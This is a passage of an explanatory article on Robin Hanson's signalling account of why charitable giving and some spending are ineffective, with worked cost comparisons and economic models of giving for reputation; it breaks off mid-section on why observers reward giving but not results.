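# Signalling as an explanation of ineffective giving and wasteful spending

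## What the signalling account says and the ideas it uses

In economics and biology, a signal is an action from which observers infer a quality of the actor that they cannot see directly, such as kindness, loyalty or wealth. The economist Robin Hanson and others have used this idea to explain why much of the money given to charity, and some consumer spending, achieves far less than it could elsewhere. Americans give about $500 billion a year to charity, some 2% of gross domestic product, and most of it goes to charities other than the most effective ones, as Schubert and Caviola (2024) report in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, a book on the psychology of giving.

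### Guide dogs and trachoma

The usual illustration compares two ways of spending money on blindness. In the United States, sponsoring one guide dog "from birth to career" costs $50,000, according to Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Guide Dogs UK's *Guide dog facts* gives a higher British figure of £77,000 to breed, raise and train each dog, plus £25,000 to support the dog's partnership with its owner. A dog works for seven or eight years on average, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Seeing Eye, another American school, so the American price is about $6,000 to $7,200 per year of guiding.

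Trachoma is a bacterial eye infection found in very poor places. After years of repeated infection, the eyelid scars and turns inward, and the lashes scrape the eye, a painful condition called trichiasis. Untreated, it can permanently cloud the cornea. About 1.9 million people are blind or visually impaired because of trachoma, according to the World Health Organization's *Trachoma* (2026). Surgeons can turn the lid back out, and they treated 98,829 people in 2025. The Trachoma Coalition's *Key statistics* puts the number of people with trichiasis at 1.2 million in March 2026. *Global surgery and the neglected tropical diseases* estimates that the operation costs about $40.

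Not every operation prevents a case of blindness, though, because some patients would never have gone blind and in others the lashes turn inward again. The cost per case prevented is therefore the price of an operation divided by the chance that the patient would otherwise have gone blind, and again by the chance that the repair lasts. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, made this calculation in *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009), using a price of $20 to $60 and assuming that half of the repairs fail. Preventing a case costs $80 to $240 if half of the patients would have gone blind, and well over $1,000 if only one in twenty would have.

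Newer figures change the estimate less than one might expect. *Study identifies patients at higher risk of trichiasis returning after surgery*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes research in which trichiasis returned in 13.4% of eyelids within a year of surgery. *Trachomatous Trichiasis and its Management in Endemic Countries* (Rajak, Collin and Burton, 2012) shows that earlier studies found recurrence rates from 8% in Ethiopia to 62% in Oman. If an operation costs $40, trichiasis recurs in 13.4% of cases and, as GiveWell roughly guesses, 10–30% of patients would go blind without surgery, preventing a case of blindness costs about $150 to $460. Under the pessimistic assumption that one in twenty would go blind, it costs about $920. Rajak and colleagues also cite a 30-year surgical programme in Burma that spent $193 per case of visual impairment prevented, and $41 per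 case in its last ten years.

So the price of one American guide dog would be enough to prevent perhaps 100 to 300 people from going blind, or about 50 on the pessimistic assumption. Even 50 to one is a very large difference, because a guide dog helps a blind person get around but does not restore their sight.

People have often quoted the comparison between guide dogs and trachoma surgery more confidently than the evidence allows. The philosopher Peter Singer told a TED audience in 2013 that $20 to $50 would "cure" a person blind from trachoma. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) objected that such blindness is irreversible and that the figures behind the claim were weak. Singer replied that he should have said "preventing", and an infectious-disease doctor defended about $100 per case as reasonable. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) use the same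 figure in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, comparing it with $50,000 for a guide dog. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, have since mostly stopped using the example. According to *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023), this is because nobody has evaluated a vision-surgery charity well enough to tell a persuaded listener where to send the money.

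### Effectiveness, and by whose standard

The effectiveness of a gift is the good it does per dollar. For an ordinary donor, this means the good done by the next dollar, since the charity will spend its other income anyway. David Reinstein and colleagues put this formally in *The puzzle and challenge*, a chapter of an online research review. If a charity with total donations *G* produces a benefit *B*(*G*), the effectiveness of a small gift is the slope *B*′(*G*). This slope is the output per dollar (operations, say) multiplied by the benefit per output (blindness prevented per operation). The GiveWell sum corrected the benefit per output.

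Outcome-optimising means choosing the option that one expects to advance the stated goal most for the money. A small donor who did this would give everything to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. If all donors did this and shared a goal, money would go to the best opportunities until the last dollar did equal good at every charity that received anything. GiveWell works roughly this way on a large scale. In 2025 it generally considered only grants it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as a fixed benchmark.

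Whether a gift to a guide-dog school is "suboptimal" depends on whose goal we use to judge it. It is a bad choice for a donor who says she wants to spare as many people as possible from blindness, but not for a neighbour who wants blind people in his town to cross the road safely. Both gifts fall short by the standard of total welfare, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally wherever they live. Schubert and Caviola adopt something close to this standard, and concede that not everyone agrees that people in rich countries should put distant strangers before compatriots. Deciding what belongs in the total is also difficult. In a comment that Reinstein and colleagues reproduce, Jason Schukraft points out that if art has value in itself, one cannot easily call a gift to a museum ineffective.

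The signalling account is a claim about motives, so the donor's stated aim is the more useful standard for testing it. If someone says a gift is for helping the blind but shows no interest in how many blind people it helps, that needs explaining, whatever one thinks about total welfare. Caviola and colleagues note that donors often name effectiveness as a primary motive when researchers ask them. They add that donors dislike waste within a cause but seldom use effectiveness to choose between causes.

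### How far charities differ, according to experts

Experts think that the guide-dog comparison is not unusual. In a survey published in 2020, they judged the most effective charities working on global poverty to be about 100 times as cost-effective as typical charities in the same field, a much larger difference than donors imagine. Schubert and Caviola state the result more broadly, as "at least 100 times" the average charity, but the narrower wording in the earlier review by Caviola and colleagues is safer to rely on.

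Comparisons are firmest in health, because health economists have a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by how healthy it is. *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* estimates that bednets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, or roughly $100 per QALY. Reinstein and colleagues report that granting a dying child's wish through the charity Make-A-Wish costs over $11,000 on average, which would be enough to save two lives with bednets. Experts have no agreed measure for education, homelessness or the arts.

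The hundredfold figure is a summary of opinion, and there is reason to think that estimates of the best charities' effectiveness run high. GiveWell remarked in 2017, while studying cataract surgery, that its cost estimates generally rise the longer it works on them. The trachoma figure also rose, from under $20 in an early essay by the philosopher Toby Ord to several hundred dollars on the assumptions above. In the discussion beneath the 2017 fact-check, one commenter guessed that indirect effects on both sides, such as what a guide dog's owner goes on to do for others, might shrink a thousandfold gap to between fivefold and fiftyfold. Even a fivefold gap would matter to a donor who cared mainly about results.

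### Costly signals

The signalling account is meant to explain why donors ignore the results of their giving. On this account, people give to charity, and buy many things, more to be well regarded than to achieve results. Observers usually see the act or the amount but seldom the result, so the result has little influence on the choice.

Hanson has argued for this view on his blog Overcoming Bias and, with Kevin Simler, in the book *The Elephant in the Brain*. The underlying theory dates from 1973, when the economist Michael Spence asked why employers pay more to people with degrees and showed that they might do so even if students learned nothing useful. Suppose half of all workers are able and worth $200,000 to an employer, the other half are worth $100,000, and employers cannot tell them apart at an interview. A degree costs an able student $75,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student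 $150,000 because he has to struggle for longer. Employers pay graduates $200,000 and everyone else $100,000.

| | Without a degree | With a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Able worker | $100,000 | $200,000 − $75,000 = $125,000 |
| Less able worker | $100,000 | $200,000 − $150,000 = $50,000 |

Able workers gain $25,000 by taking the degree, while less able workers would lose $50,000 and so don't take it. Employers then find that graduates are better workers and keep paying them more. The degree is a costly signal, meaning that observers believe it because people who lack the quality it signals would find it too expensive to send. A high cost alone is not enough, because if the degree cost everybody $75,000, everybody would buy one and employers would learn nothing from it.

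The arrangement is also wasteful. If degrees did not exist, employers would pay every worker the average, $150,000, and in this example even the able workers would be better off. But an able worker would not gain by skipping the degree on her own, because employers would take her for one of the less able.

A gift can work in the same way. Suppose that giving away $1,000 feels like a loss of $400 to a kind person, who enjoys helping, and like a loss of the full $1,000 to a cold one. If a reputation for kindness is worth $700 in friends and favours, only the kind person gives, and observers are right to think well of her. This calculation does not include what the $1,000 achieved. Conspicuous consumption, which means buying visible goods to display wealth or standing, has the same structure. An expensive watch is a smaller sacrifice for a rich buyer than for a poor one, and its accuracy hardly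 matters to the signal.

The argument so far does not explain why signalling would make giving ineffective. A kind person could choose the trachoma surgery, and observers who knew the figures could take that choice as better evidence of kindness than a gift to the guide-dog school. Signalling produces ineffective giving only if observers fail to notice effectiveness or fail to reward it. Caviola and colleagues believe that observers do fail in this way, perhaps because results have historically been hard to track. Whether they do is an empirical question, and much of the case for the signalling account depends on the answer.

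The signalling account also depends on observability, which is how much of a choice others can see, including the act, the amount, the recipient and the result. Guiding Eyes for the Blind offers donors a "paw" on a wall for $1,000 to $2,500 and lets them name a puppy for $7,500. Both make a gift visible, but the paw also honours a loved one, and a donor might want it for that reason alone.

### Regard, self-regard and warm glow

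Three rewards of giving are easy to confuse. Social image is what other people think of the donor, and self-image is what donors think of themselves. Warm glow is satisfaction from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Someone who leaves cash in a collection box in an empty church gains nothing in social image, but may think better of themselves and may also have enjoyed giving.

Warm glow comes from economics, where James Andreoni introduced it as an alternative to pure altruism. A purely altruistic donor cares about the total that a cause receives, whoever pays. If a stranger gives an extra $100 to the trachoma programme, the altruistic donor can give less and still be content. A warm-glow donor cares about the size of her own sacrifice, so the stranger's gift is no substitute. In the simplest warm-glow model, as in the signalling account, donors do not consider effectiveness,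 so evidence that they neglect results does not favour either explanation.

Warm glow also overlaps with image motives. It may consist partly of pleasure at being admired, or of relief at not being a mean person. Andreoni later called it "only a convenient reduced-form representation" of deeper motives, in a passage that Reinstein and colleagues quote. Changing how visible a gift is to others gives a better test of why people give, since an audience should matter a good deal to someone who gives for social image and much less to someone who gives for self-image.

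### Sincere feeling and its origins

The signalling account does not require donors to be consciously trying to signal. A proximate explanation identifies the feeling that prompts an act, while an ultimate explanation identifies why people came to have that feeling. For example, people eat cake because it tastes sweet, and they like sweetness because it marked energy-rich food for their ancestors. Both explanations are true, even if people don't think about the second when they eat cake.

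Suppose a man watches a film about a blind woman and her dog, feels sympathy for her and sends $50. He tells no one, and if asked why he gave, he would truthfully say that he felt for her. The signalling account could still be correct about him at the ultimate level. People who were visibly moved by suffering may have won more friends and allies, and evolution or upbringing may therefore have left most of us quick to feel warm sympathy. Sympathy with that history would respond to a face and a story, which onlookers can share, but barely to a cost per case.

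This makes the account more plausible but harder to test. Anonymous gifts are evidence against the claim that donors consciously seek regard. They are easier to reconcile with the claim that compassion was shaped by the rewards of being seen to care, because the same feeling may lead people to give when nobody is watching. Schubert and Caviola offer another ultimate explanation, that altruistic feeling is narrow because it evolved for cooperation in small groups. Such a feeling would favour neighbours over strangers even if nobody cared about reputation.

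### The rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with signalling. Donors may want results but hold mistaken beliefs about charities. They may not know how much charities differ, or they may judge a charity by its overhead, the share of its budget spent on administration and fundraising. Donors may also follow personal preferences, giving to guide dogs because they love dogs or had a blind father. They may use rules of thumb, such as splitting their money among several charities, to avoid the work of comparing them. Or they may want to think well of themselves, which they can do by giving to almost any decent cause.

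Several of these explanations can be true of the same donor, and signalling might explain why some of the other causes persist. An investor with a false belief about a company loses money and so has a reason to find out, but a donor with a false belief about a charity loses nothing she would notice. If her friends admire the gift anyway, she has little reason to look into it.

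## Robin Hanson's argument that charity is not about helping

Hanson's main argument for signalling is that people ordinarily give in ways he thinks they would not if they wanted to help. His slogan "Charity isn't about Helping" comes from *Politics isn't about Policy*, a post on Overcoming Bias that lists fourteen claims of this form, including that medicine isn't about health and that school isn't about learning.

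In the same post, Hanson explains that "X is not about Y" means that people commonly say Y drives X, but some other function Z drives it more. The slogan therefore does not imply that nobody cares about helping. Hanson would be right if the wish to look kind accounted for 60% of giving and the wish to help for 40%. In *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he compares the stated motive to the excuse "the dog ate my homework", which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

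It is less clear what it means to say that giving is partly about helping and partly about winning regard, since the two motives may explain different decisions. A woman may decide to give as much as $1,000 because she wants to help blind people, but choose the guide-dog school because her friends support it and she wants their regard. Most of Hanson's evidence concerns the choice of charity, which also mainly determines how much good the money does.

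The post is about politics. Hanson writes that high-school students eagerly elect class presidents even though they have little idea what policies a president could influence, and that the result mostly settles which group of students has higher status. He thinks adult elections are similar. He argues the same way about charity, looking for cases where people serve its official purpose badly, continue anyway, and seem to get something else from it.

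### Alex Grass's gifts

In *Lost Charity*, Hanson applies this reasoning to Alex Grass, who founded Rite Aid and built it into one of the largest drugstore chains in the United States. His obituary listed gifts of $14.5 million for a medical building at a hospital in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and $1.5 million for a business school at the local community college. He also gave the University of Florida $1.5 million for a chair in Jewish studies and a new law school building. The medical building and the business school bear his name.

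Hanson calls Grass a hero for the drugstores, because new products and organisations are mainly what made people rich. He thinks the gifts were largely wasted, because medicine and academia are mainly wasteful signals and there is already too much of both. He argues that the money would have done far more good funding attempts at innovation, but most such attempts fail, and failure would not have made Grass look good. Hanson also sees the gifts as a show of loyalty to the donor's circle, since hospital wings come with grand ceremonies and people in that circle are more likely than most to use them. He concludes that society should be less willing to support such giving with tax deductions.

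This is weak evidence about Grass's motives. Even if innovation would have done more good, the argument also requires that Grass knew this, and Hanson gives no evidence that he did. If Grass believed that hospitals save lives, he could have paid for a medical building purely to help. The premise about medicine is itself one of Hanson's fourteen claims, so a reader who doubts it has little reason to accept the conclusion about Grass. Hanson was also guessing about the ceremonies and the social circle from an obituary. GiveWell, itself critical of charities, quoted the post in *Charity isn't about helping* (2009) and described Hanson as even more critical.

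Grass's choice of recipients is better evidence for Hanson's argument. Two of the three institutions were in Harrisburg, and Grass had earned his law degree at the third. Gratitude could explain this choice even if he wasn't trying to impress anyone. It is a weaker explanation for the name on the medical building, since naming a building doesn't help patients. But hospitals routinely offer to name buildings after large donors, and a donor who accepts might have given the money anyway.

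### Why a thirteenth storey earns no credit

Hanson's second example does not depend on a low opinion of hospitals. *Marginal charity* (Hanson, 2012) starts from the fact that people and companies set prices, qualities and locations to suit themselves. The choice that is best for them is usually not the best for everyone, because some of the harms and benefits fall on others. Moving slightly towards the choice that is best for everyone leaves the chooser only very slightly worse off and can help other people a lot.

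In the podcast interview he illustrates this with a property developer whose most profitable building would have 12 storeys, while the best height for the world is perhaps 14. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so a 13-storey building is almost as profitable. If adding *x* storeys to the 12 reduces profit by $50,000 × *x*² and gives other people benefits worth $200,000 × *x*, the benefit per dollar of lost profit is 4/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks.

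| Extra storeys (*x*) | Profit lost | Benefit to others | Benefit per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a little more floor space) | $500 | $20,000 | $40 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $4 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $2 |
| 3 | $450,000 | $600,000 | $1.33 |

With these invented figures, the total gain minus the lost profit is greatest at 14 storeys. But the thirteenth storey is a much better bargain than the fourteenth, which costs another $150,000 for the same $200,000 of benefit. Hanson thinks the principle applies to thousands of everyday choices, such as leaving for work five minutes earlier to avoid adding to the worst of the traffic. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes him calling small adjustments of this kind "by far the most cost-effective way to help the world".

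Few people seem to practise marginal charity on purpose. According to the EA Forum's entry *Marginal charity*, Simler and Hanson suggest that this is because such acts look just like ordinary self-interest. A passer-by who sees a 13-storey building cannot tell that 12 storeys would have been more profitable. Even if the developer published his accounts, he would not gain much credit, because an uncaring developer could also give up $50,000 on a large project without much pain. Marginal charity is efficient because it costs the giver little, but this also makes it a poor signal. Hanson (2014), in *Neglecting win-win help*, points out that a simply selfish person would be least attracted to acts that help others at his own expense. Observers looking for kindness therefore learn more from sacrifices than from acts that help everybody.

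Well-informed observers could admire a donor for choosing trachoma surgery over a guide dog, but they would find it much harder to admire the developer because they cannot see what he would have built if he had been selfish.

Critics of marginal charity have mostly argued that it would not achieve much. One commenter on the post objected that it could do little good in total, because the sacrifice grows quickly as the adjustments get larger. Hanson appears to have replied that the help most people give others is also small. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, doubted that the benefits would justify the effort of thinking about so many minor choices. Hanson answered that people could adopt general policies, such as being slightly nicer to everyone.

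Wiblin's doubt also makes the neglect of marginal charity weaker evidence about people's motives. People may neglect it because it brings them no credit, but most have probably never thought of it. To practise it, they also have to know which direction of change would benefit the public, and Hanson says that it "helps to be an economist" to work that out. Developers who already have the figures and say they want to serve their city would be a better test.

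### The charity chapter of *The Elephant in the Brain*

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson examine ten areas of life, including a chapter on charity. For each area, they describe the purpose people usually state, collect behaviour that doesn't fit it, and propose another motive that fits better. They propose that people give to charity to show empathy. Someone who visibly responds to suffering shows those around him that he would probably respond to theirs, which makes him more attractive as a friend, ally or partner. This would explain why several factors affect giving despite having little to do with its results.

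| Influence on giving | How Simler and Hanson's theory explains it |
|---|---|
| Visibility: people prefer gifts that others will notice | A gift that nobody notices earns no credit |
| Peer pressure: people give when friends or colleagues ask | Refusing would make them look uncaring to people who matter to them |
| Closeness: people help those nearby first | Neighbours and allies learn that they can expect help |
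| Relatability: one person's story moves donors more than a statistic | Donors want to show that they are quick to feel sympathy |
| Mating: people give more readily when someone attractive asks | Generosity makes the donor more appealing as a partner |

Shortform's *Why Do People Donate to Charity*, a summary of the chapter, illustrates the effect of visibility with United Way, a large American charity. Donors may choose it over a more effective but less well-known one partly because other people will recognise the name.

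Hanson adds further puzzles in the interview. Donors seldom look up how effective a charity is, and charities often have no such data. Many donors split their money instead of giving it all to the most effective charity they can find. Highly paid lawyers serve soup when an hour's fees would pay several people to do it. He also thinks young people are keener to give time and money than people of 40 or 50, who have more money and better judgement. His explanation is that most people form their friendships and marriages when young, so a reputation for kindness is most useful then. He cites no figures to show that the young give more.

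Wiblin asked why donors don't prefer to look like people who choose their charities carefully. Hanson answered that a friend in trouble can tell you what he needs, so he needs you to care when he asks, not to be good at research. If you always helped whoever in the world needed it most, you would almost never help him. *Should charity begin at home?*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, describes a study that gives this some support. The psychologist Molly Crockett and her team surveyed over 2,000 people and found that they liked leaders to help those in greatest need regardless of personal ties, but were less enthusiastic about a friend or spouse who did so.

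Hanson gave a different reason when he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018). He said the main problem with signalling is that "our audiences are too ignorant". If people knew which medicines worked, for instance, those who wanted to impress them would have to choose medicines that worked. Similarly, he told Wiblin that a donor who wants credit for an effective gift must first convince other people that it is effective.

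If observers are merely ignorant, publishing better information about charities should lead donors to give more effectively. If observers instead want friends who put friends first, it might help donors choose between two local shelters but would do little for trachoma patients in Ethiopia. Both explanations could be partly true, but Hanson does not say how much weight each should have.

Some facts about giving seem to conflict with the theory. Many donors worry about fraud and fundraising costs, which seems to show concern for results. Hanson says that donors want to seem caring without seeming like dupes, and a charity that steals from them makes them look like dupes in a way that careless spending doesn't. Many donors also give to strangers abroad, who will never be their allies. He thinks such gifts are fine as part of a "portfolio of caring", and that friends become uneasy only when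 a person cares about nothing else.

Each answer is reasonable, but together they make the theory very flexible. It can explain gifts to neighbours and gifts to strangers, and donors who ignore results and donors who worry about waste. Wiblin raised this objection about hidden motives in general, saying one could invent a signalling story for the opposite of almost any behaviour. Hanson replied that the details decide between theories. His best example comes from education, and he mentions nothing as precise about charity. Employers reward the final year of high school or college about three times as much as other years, although students learn no more in it, which is hard to explain if they are rewarding learning.

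### How much of behaviour is signalling?

Cowen asked Hanson for a "short, quick, and dirty answer" on how much of human behaviour ultimately stems from signalling. Hanson said, "In a rich society like ours, well over 90 percent." When Cowen asked which voluntary activities have the least to do with signalling, Hanson suggested scratching your butt, because nobody finds it impressive or endearing. Cowen writes in *Discover Your Inner Economist* that Hanson comes close to a "single cause" theory of human behaviour.

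The 90% figure is an offhand guess about all behaviour, and nobody can measure it. It also includes behaviour that signalling explains only at the ultimate level. Later in the conversation, Hanson stated the book's thesis more cautiously, saying that in many areas of life, perhaps most, people's real motives are often more selfish than their stated ones, and that showing off is a large part of them. One can accept that thesis about charity without accepting the 90% figure.

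Many people hear the claim as an accusation and respond by arguing that they, at least, give to charity in order to help. In *'About' Isn't About You*, Hanson compares this to telling people that the sky is really the roof of a cave, held up by trees, and hearing them reply that they have always been big supporters of trees. He says he is describing how everyone breaks norms that everyone praises, and that he wants to understand the world before anyone decides whom to shame. When people say that they simply follow their sincere feelings, he answers that such feelings have a further explanation, as hunger does (quoted in Econlib, 2017).

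Hanson is right that a few exceptions cannot refute a claim about what usually drives giving. But they are still evidence, and enough of them would make the claim false. He also sometimes goes beyond description. In *Lost Charity*, he named a man who had just died and contrasted him with philanthropists "who actually wanted more to do good than to look good".

In *Toward More Direct Signals*, from about January 2025, Hanson asked why people use expensive and indirect methods to show others that they are rich, clever or healthy, which he called "a key signaling question". A rich man could publish his bank balance instead of buying a sports car. Hanson thinks people avoid direct signals because they do not like to admit that they are signalling. The owner of a sports car can say that he bought it because he loves driving.

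This helps to explain why wasteful signals persist even when less wasteful ones are available. It also led Hanson to suggest making incomes public, because he expects that people need to display less wealth when anyone can look up their income. Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland have all at times opened parts of individual tax records to the public. Hanson would also consider compulsory health and intelligence tests with published results. One reader objected that groups hold together better when members in the middle ranks can treat each other as equals, and that vague signals let them do so.

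The post doesn't propose a way to signal kindness, which is harder to measure than wealth. A public register of donations would show how much people give and to whom. It might reduce the need for plaques and galas, but it would reward donors for the size of their gifts rather than the results.

### Would a sincere but careless helper give in the same way?

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Investment and Inefficient Charity* describes a talk by Hanson. Hanson listed many ways to make donations more effective, observed that almost nobody uses them, and concluded that people don't really care about charity and are just trying to look good. As Alexander summarizes it, the argument has a gap, because someone can want to help and still give little thought to how.

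A woman can truly want other people to be better off without ever comparing charities. She may give to United Way because she has heard of it, and to a family whose house burned down because it happened on her street. A photograph of one child may move her more than a statistic. She may make several small gifts because she receives several appeals, and serve soup because that is how she pictures helping. She may never have heard of marginal charity. She could do all of this with nobody watching, so these habits are weak evidence that donors are signalling.

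Hanson answers theories of error by arguing that mistakes should go in both directions. If people wanted to get well but were unsure which treatments worked, they would choose some bad ones and miss some good ones, but they would not consistently buy too much medicine. By the same reasoning, mistaken donors should sometimes give too much to distant strangers, not always too little. This argument holds only if donors' mistakes are independent. Most people hear far more about needs close to home and respond more to faces than to numbers, so sincere donors could easily all err in the same direction.

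He also argues that people are suspiciously selective about what they learn. Students choose a major without knowing what jobs it leads to, but know a lot about their dormitory and meal plan. Similarly, a donor may read a dozen reviews before buying a $50 kettle and none before giving $500 to a charity. That suggests she cares less about the results of the gift than about the quality of the kettle. But this doesn't show that she cares most about her reputation, since she might also be giving for warm glow or to think well of herself.

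In *A theory of good intentions* (2020), the economist Paul Niehaus models an altruist who takes satisfaction from what he believes his gift achieved, rather than from what it actually achieved. Such a donor has reason to avoid some of the information that could guide his choice. He also has reason to avoid all feedback afterwards, since it can no longer improve the gift but could still spoil his pleasure in it. Charities can then raise more money by withholding certain kinds of information. The model produces the behaviour Hanson finds suspicious, with donors who ignore effectiveness and charities that do not report it, without assuming that anyone is trying to impress others.

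Nintil's review of the book, *it is about signaling! :)*, reaches a similar view. The reviewer accepts most of what Simler and Hanson say about how people behave, including that charity is not just about helping others as efficiently as possible, but disagrees with how they interpret that behaviour.

Signalling has a clearer advantage where giving depends on who is watching or asking. A careless helper has no obvious reason to give more when a gift will be public, except perhaps to inspire others. In *Hey Look at Me*, Karlan and McConnell (2013) report a field experiment with a Yale service club in which promising donors public recognition increased giving. They then tested in a laboratory whether people give publicly mainly to influence other people's gifts, and the evidence went against this explanation. Peer pressure is more ambiguous, because a friend's request is also a recommendation,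 and a kind person may not want to disappoint a friend.

The evidence on mating is harder to explain by carelessness. The University of Bristol's *Men donate competitively on women's fundraising webpages* describes a study of online fundraising pages by Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith. They looked at up to 15 donations that followed an unusually large one, and compared pages by the sex and attractiveness of the fundraiser and by the sex of the large donor. Men competed with other men's large gifts when the fundraiser was an attractive woman. A feeling that more was expected after a large gift would not alone explain why the response depended on the fundraiser's looks and on the sex of both donors.

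Even so, the men may not have been trying to impress anyone. In PsyPost's *Men donate competitively on attractive women's fundraising webpages*, Raihani says that people generally don't give for self-serving reasons, though their motives may have evolved because they benefited the giver.

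## How caring about reputation can reduce the good a gift does

The men who tried to outdo each other on the fundraising pages gave more than they otherwise would have, so a wish for admiration can increase the good that donors do. Whether it helps or harms depends on what onlookers conclude from a gift.

### A model of giving for regard

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model acts that cost the person who does them and mostly benefit others, such as voting, giving blood or donating to charity. Each person chooses how much to do, *a*, so as to maximise

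(*v*ₐ + *v*ₘ*y*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + *x*[*γ*ₐ*E*(*v*ₐ) − *γ*ₘ*E*(*v*ₘ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | How much she does, such as the number of dollars she gives |
| *v*ₐ | How much she values contributing, apart from any effect on her image |
| *y* | Any material reward per unit, such as a fee for giving blood |
| *v*ₘ | How much she values money |
| *C*(*a*) | What the act costs her |
| *x* | How visible the act is: how likely others are to see it, how many hear of it and how long they remember |
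| *γ*ₐ, *γ*ₘ | How much she wants to seem generous, and how much she wants not to seem greedy |
| *E*(*v*ₐ), *E*(*v*ₘ) | Observers' best estimates of *v*ₐ and *v*ₘ, given what she did and what reward she got |

The part in square brackets is her reputation. Observers cannot see how generous she is, so they estimate it from her behaviour. Their good opinion may be useful to her, for instance by making them more likely to befriend or hire her, or she may simply enjoy it.

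In the simplest case there is no material reward and people care only about seeming generous. If the cost of giving is *ka*²/2, where *k* is a constant, each person gives

*a* = *v*ₐ/*k* + *xγ*ₐ

A donor's public gift is what she would give in private plus an extra amount that is the same for everybody. Suppose the extra amount is $50, and two donors would give $100 and $300 in private. In public they give $150 and $350. Observers know about the extra $50, so they subtract it and judge both donors correctly. But neither donor can leave it out without being misjudged. If the first gave only $100 in public, observers would take her for someone who gives $50 in private. She is in much the same position as Spence's able worker, who has to buy a degree or employers will think her less able.

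The extra $50 helps when it goes to a good cause, but Bénabou and Tirole regard reputation-seeking in itself as wasteful. Observers' estimates of people are right on average, so when one donor rises in their opinion, somebody else falls. Charities can add to the waste by competing to offer supporters more impressive sacrifices to make, which burden the supporters more without producing any more of the public good.

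In this simple case, making an act more visible increases the extra amount. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of voting by mail in Switzerland. Mail ballots made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Total turnout did not rise, and it fell in small communes, where neighbours had presumably noticed who went to the polls.

Too much publicity can reduce the credit people get for a good deed, though. If some people want praise much more than others do, observers start to suspect that a very public deed was done for show.

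Material rewards can make a good deed look less generous in the same way, because observers can no longer tell generosity from greed. Bénabou and Tirole point to an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. With a fee of about $7, only 30% did, but when the women could pass the fee on to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. The men's figures were 28%, 37% and 33%. The difference between women and men fits the model if women care more about seeming compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assume rather than show. Still, the full recovery in the women's willingness when they could give the fee away is hard to explain unless they were concerned about what taking the money meant.

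Donors may have cared about how their gifts affected their view of themselves. The same equation describes self-image if the observer is the donor herself, later, when she remembers what she did but has forgotten how she felt. In that version, *x* is the chance that she forgets. The two versions are mathematically identical, so behaviour that fits the model does not by itself show that donors care what other people think.

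The model also covers only one activity at a time, so a donor decides how much to give but does not choose between guide dogs and trachoma surgery. *Bluffing in Charitable Giving* (Kaiser and Koch, 2024) extends it to donors who choose both how much to give and how many charities to support. To see how regard affects effectiveness, we need a model in which donors choose between charities that do different amounts of good.

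### Choosing between two charities

Suppose a donor can give to only one of two charities. Her gift would do 1 unit of good and earn her 8 units of regard at charity A, or do 10 units of good and earn her 2 units of regard at charity B. If she puts weight *v* on each unit of good and weight *w* on each unit of regard, A is worth *v* + 8*w* to her and B is worth 10*v* + 2*w*. She chooses A when 6*w* is greater than 9*v*, that is, when *w* is more than 1.5 times *v*.

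The threshold depends heavily on how much good she thinks B does.

| Good that she believes B does | She chooses A if *w*/*v* is above |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.17 |
| 10 units | 1.5 |
| 100 units | 16.5 |

If B does 100 times as much good as A, which is the size of gap experts believe exists, only a donor who cares extremely strongly about regard would knowingly choose A. That is a problem for explanations based on signalling alone. But a donor who thinks B is only twice as good will choose A even if she cares very little about regard. Ignorance therefore makes it much easier for regard to decide the choice, and ignorance and signalling often work together in the same person.

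The example also depends on observers preferring A. If they gave 1 unit of regard for A and 10 for B, in line with the results, B would be the better choice whatever weights she used. If they gave 8 units for either gift, regard would not affect her choice, and she would choose B as long as she cared at all about doing good and knew the facts. Wanting regard leads donors to less effective charities only when observers give more credit for something other than results, such as closeness to home or visible sympathy.

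Observers who ignore results can still do some harm if it takes work to find out which charity is better. Suppose the donor dislikes this work as much as losing 5 units of value. Finding B is worth 9*v* to her, so she will do the work if *v* is 1 but not if *v* is 0.5. If observers rewarded results, she would have a second reason to look, because finding B would also earn her regard. Without that reward, she still gives because she wants regard, but she gives badly because she cares too little about results to look for the better charity.

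Regard can also lead people to give who would otherwise give nothing. Suppose a donor has *v* = 1 and *w* = 2. Giving to A is worth 17 to her in public and 1 in private, while giving to B is worth 14 in public and 10 in private. If the gift costs her 12, she gives nothing in private and gives to A in public, so regard adds 1 unit of good. If the gift costs her 8, she gives to B in private and to A in public, so regard reduces the good done by 9 units. With these numbers, nine new donors to A would make up for one donor whom the audience drew away from B. The average gift can become less effective while the total good rises, and a society that stopped admiring donors might well do less good.

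### Why observers might reward giving but not results

Hanson has suggested that observers don't know the results, or that they want friends who put friends first. Another reason, proposed by game theorists, is that observers need to agree with each other. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) starts from a puzzle about war. Governments punish the use of chemical weapons but often tolerate the killing of far more civilians by other means. The paper's explanation is that each government wants to impose sanctions only if it expects others to do the same, and that it is much easier to agree on whether someone used chemical weapons than on whether he killed too many people.

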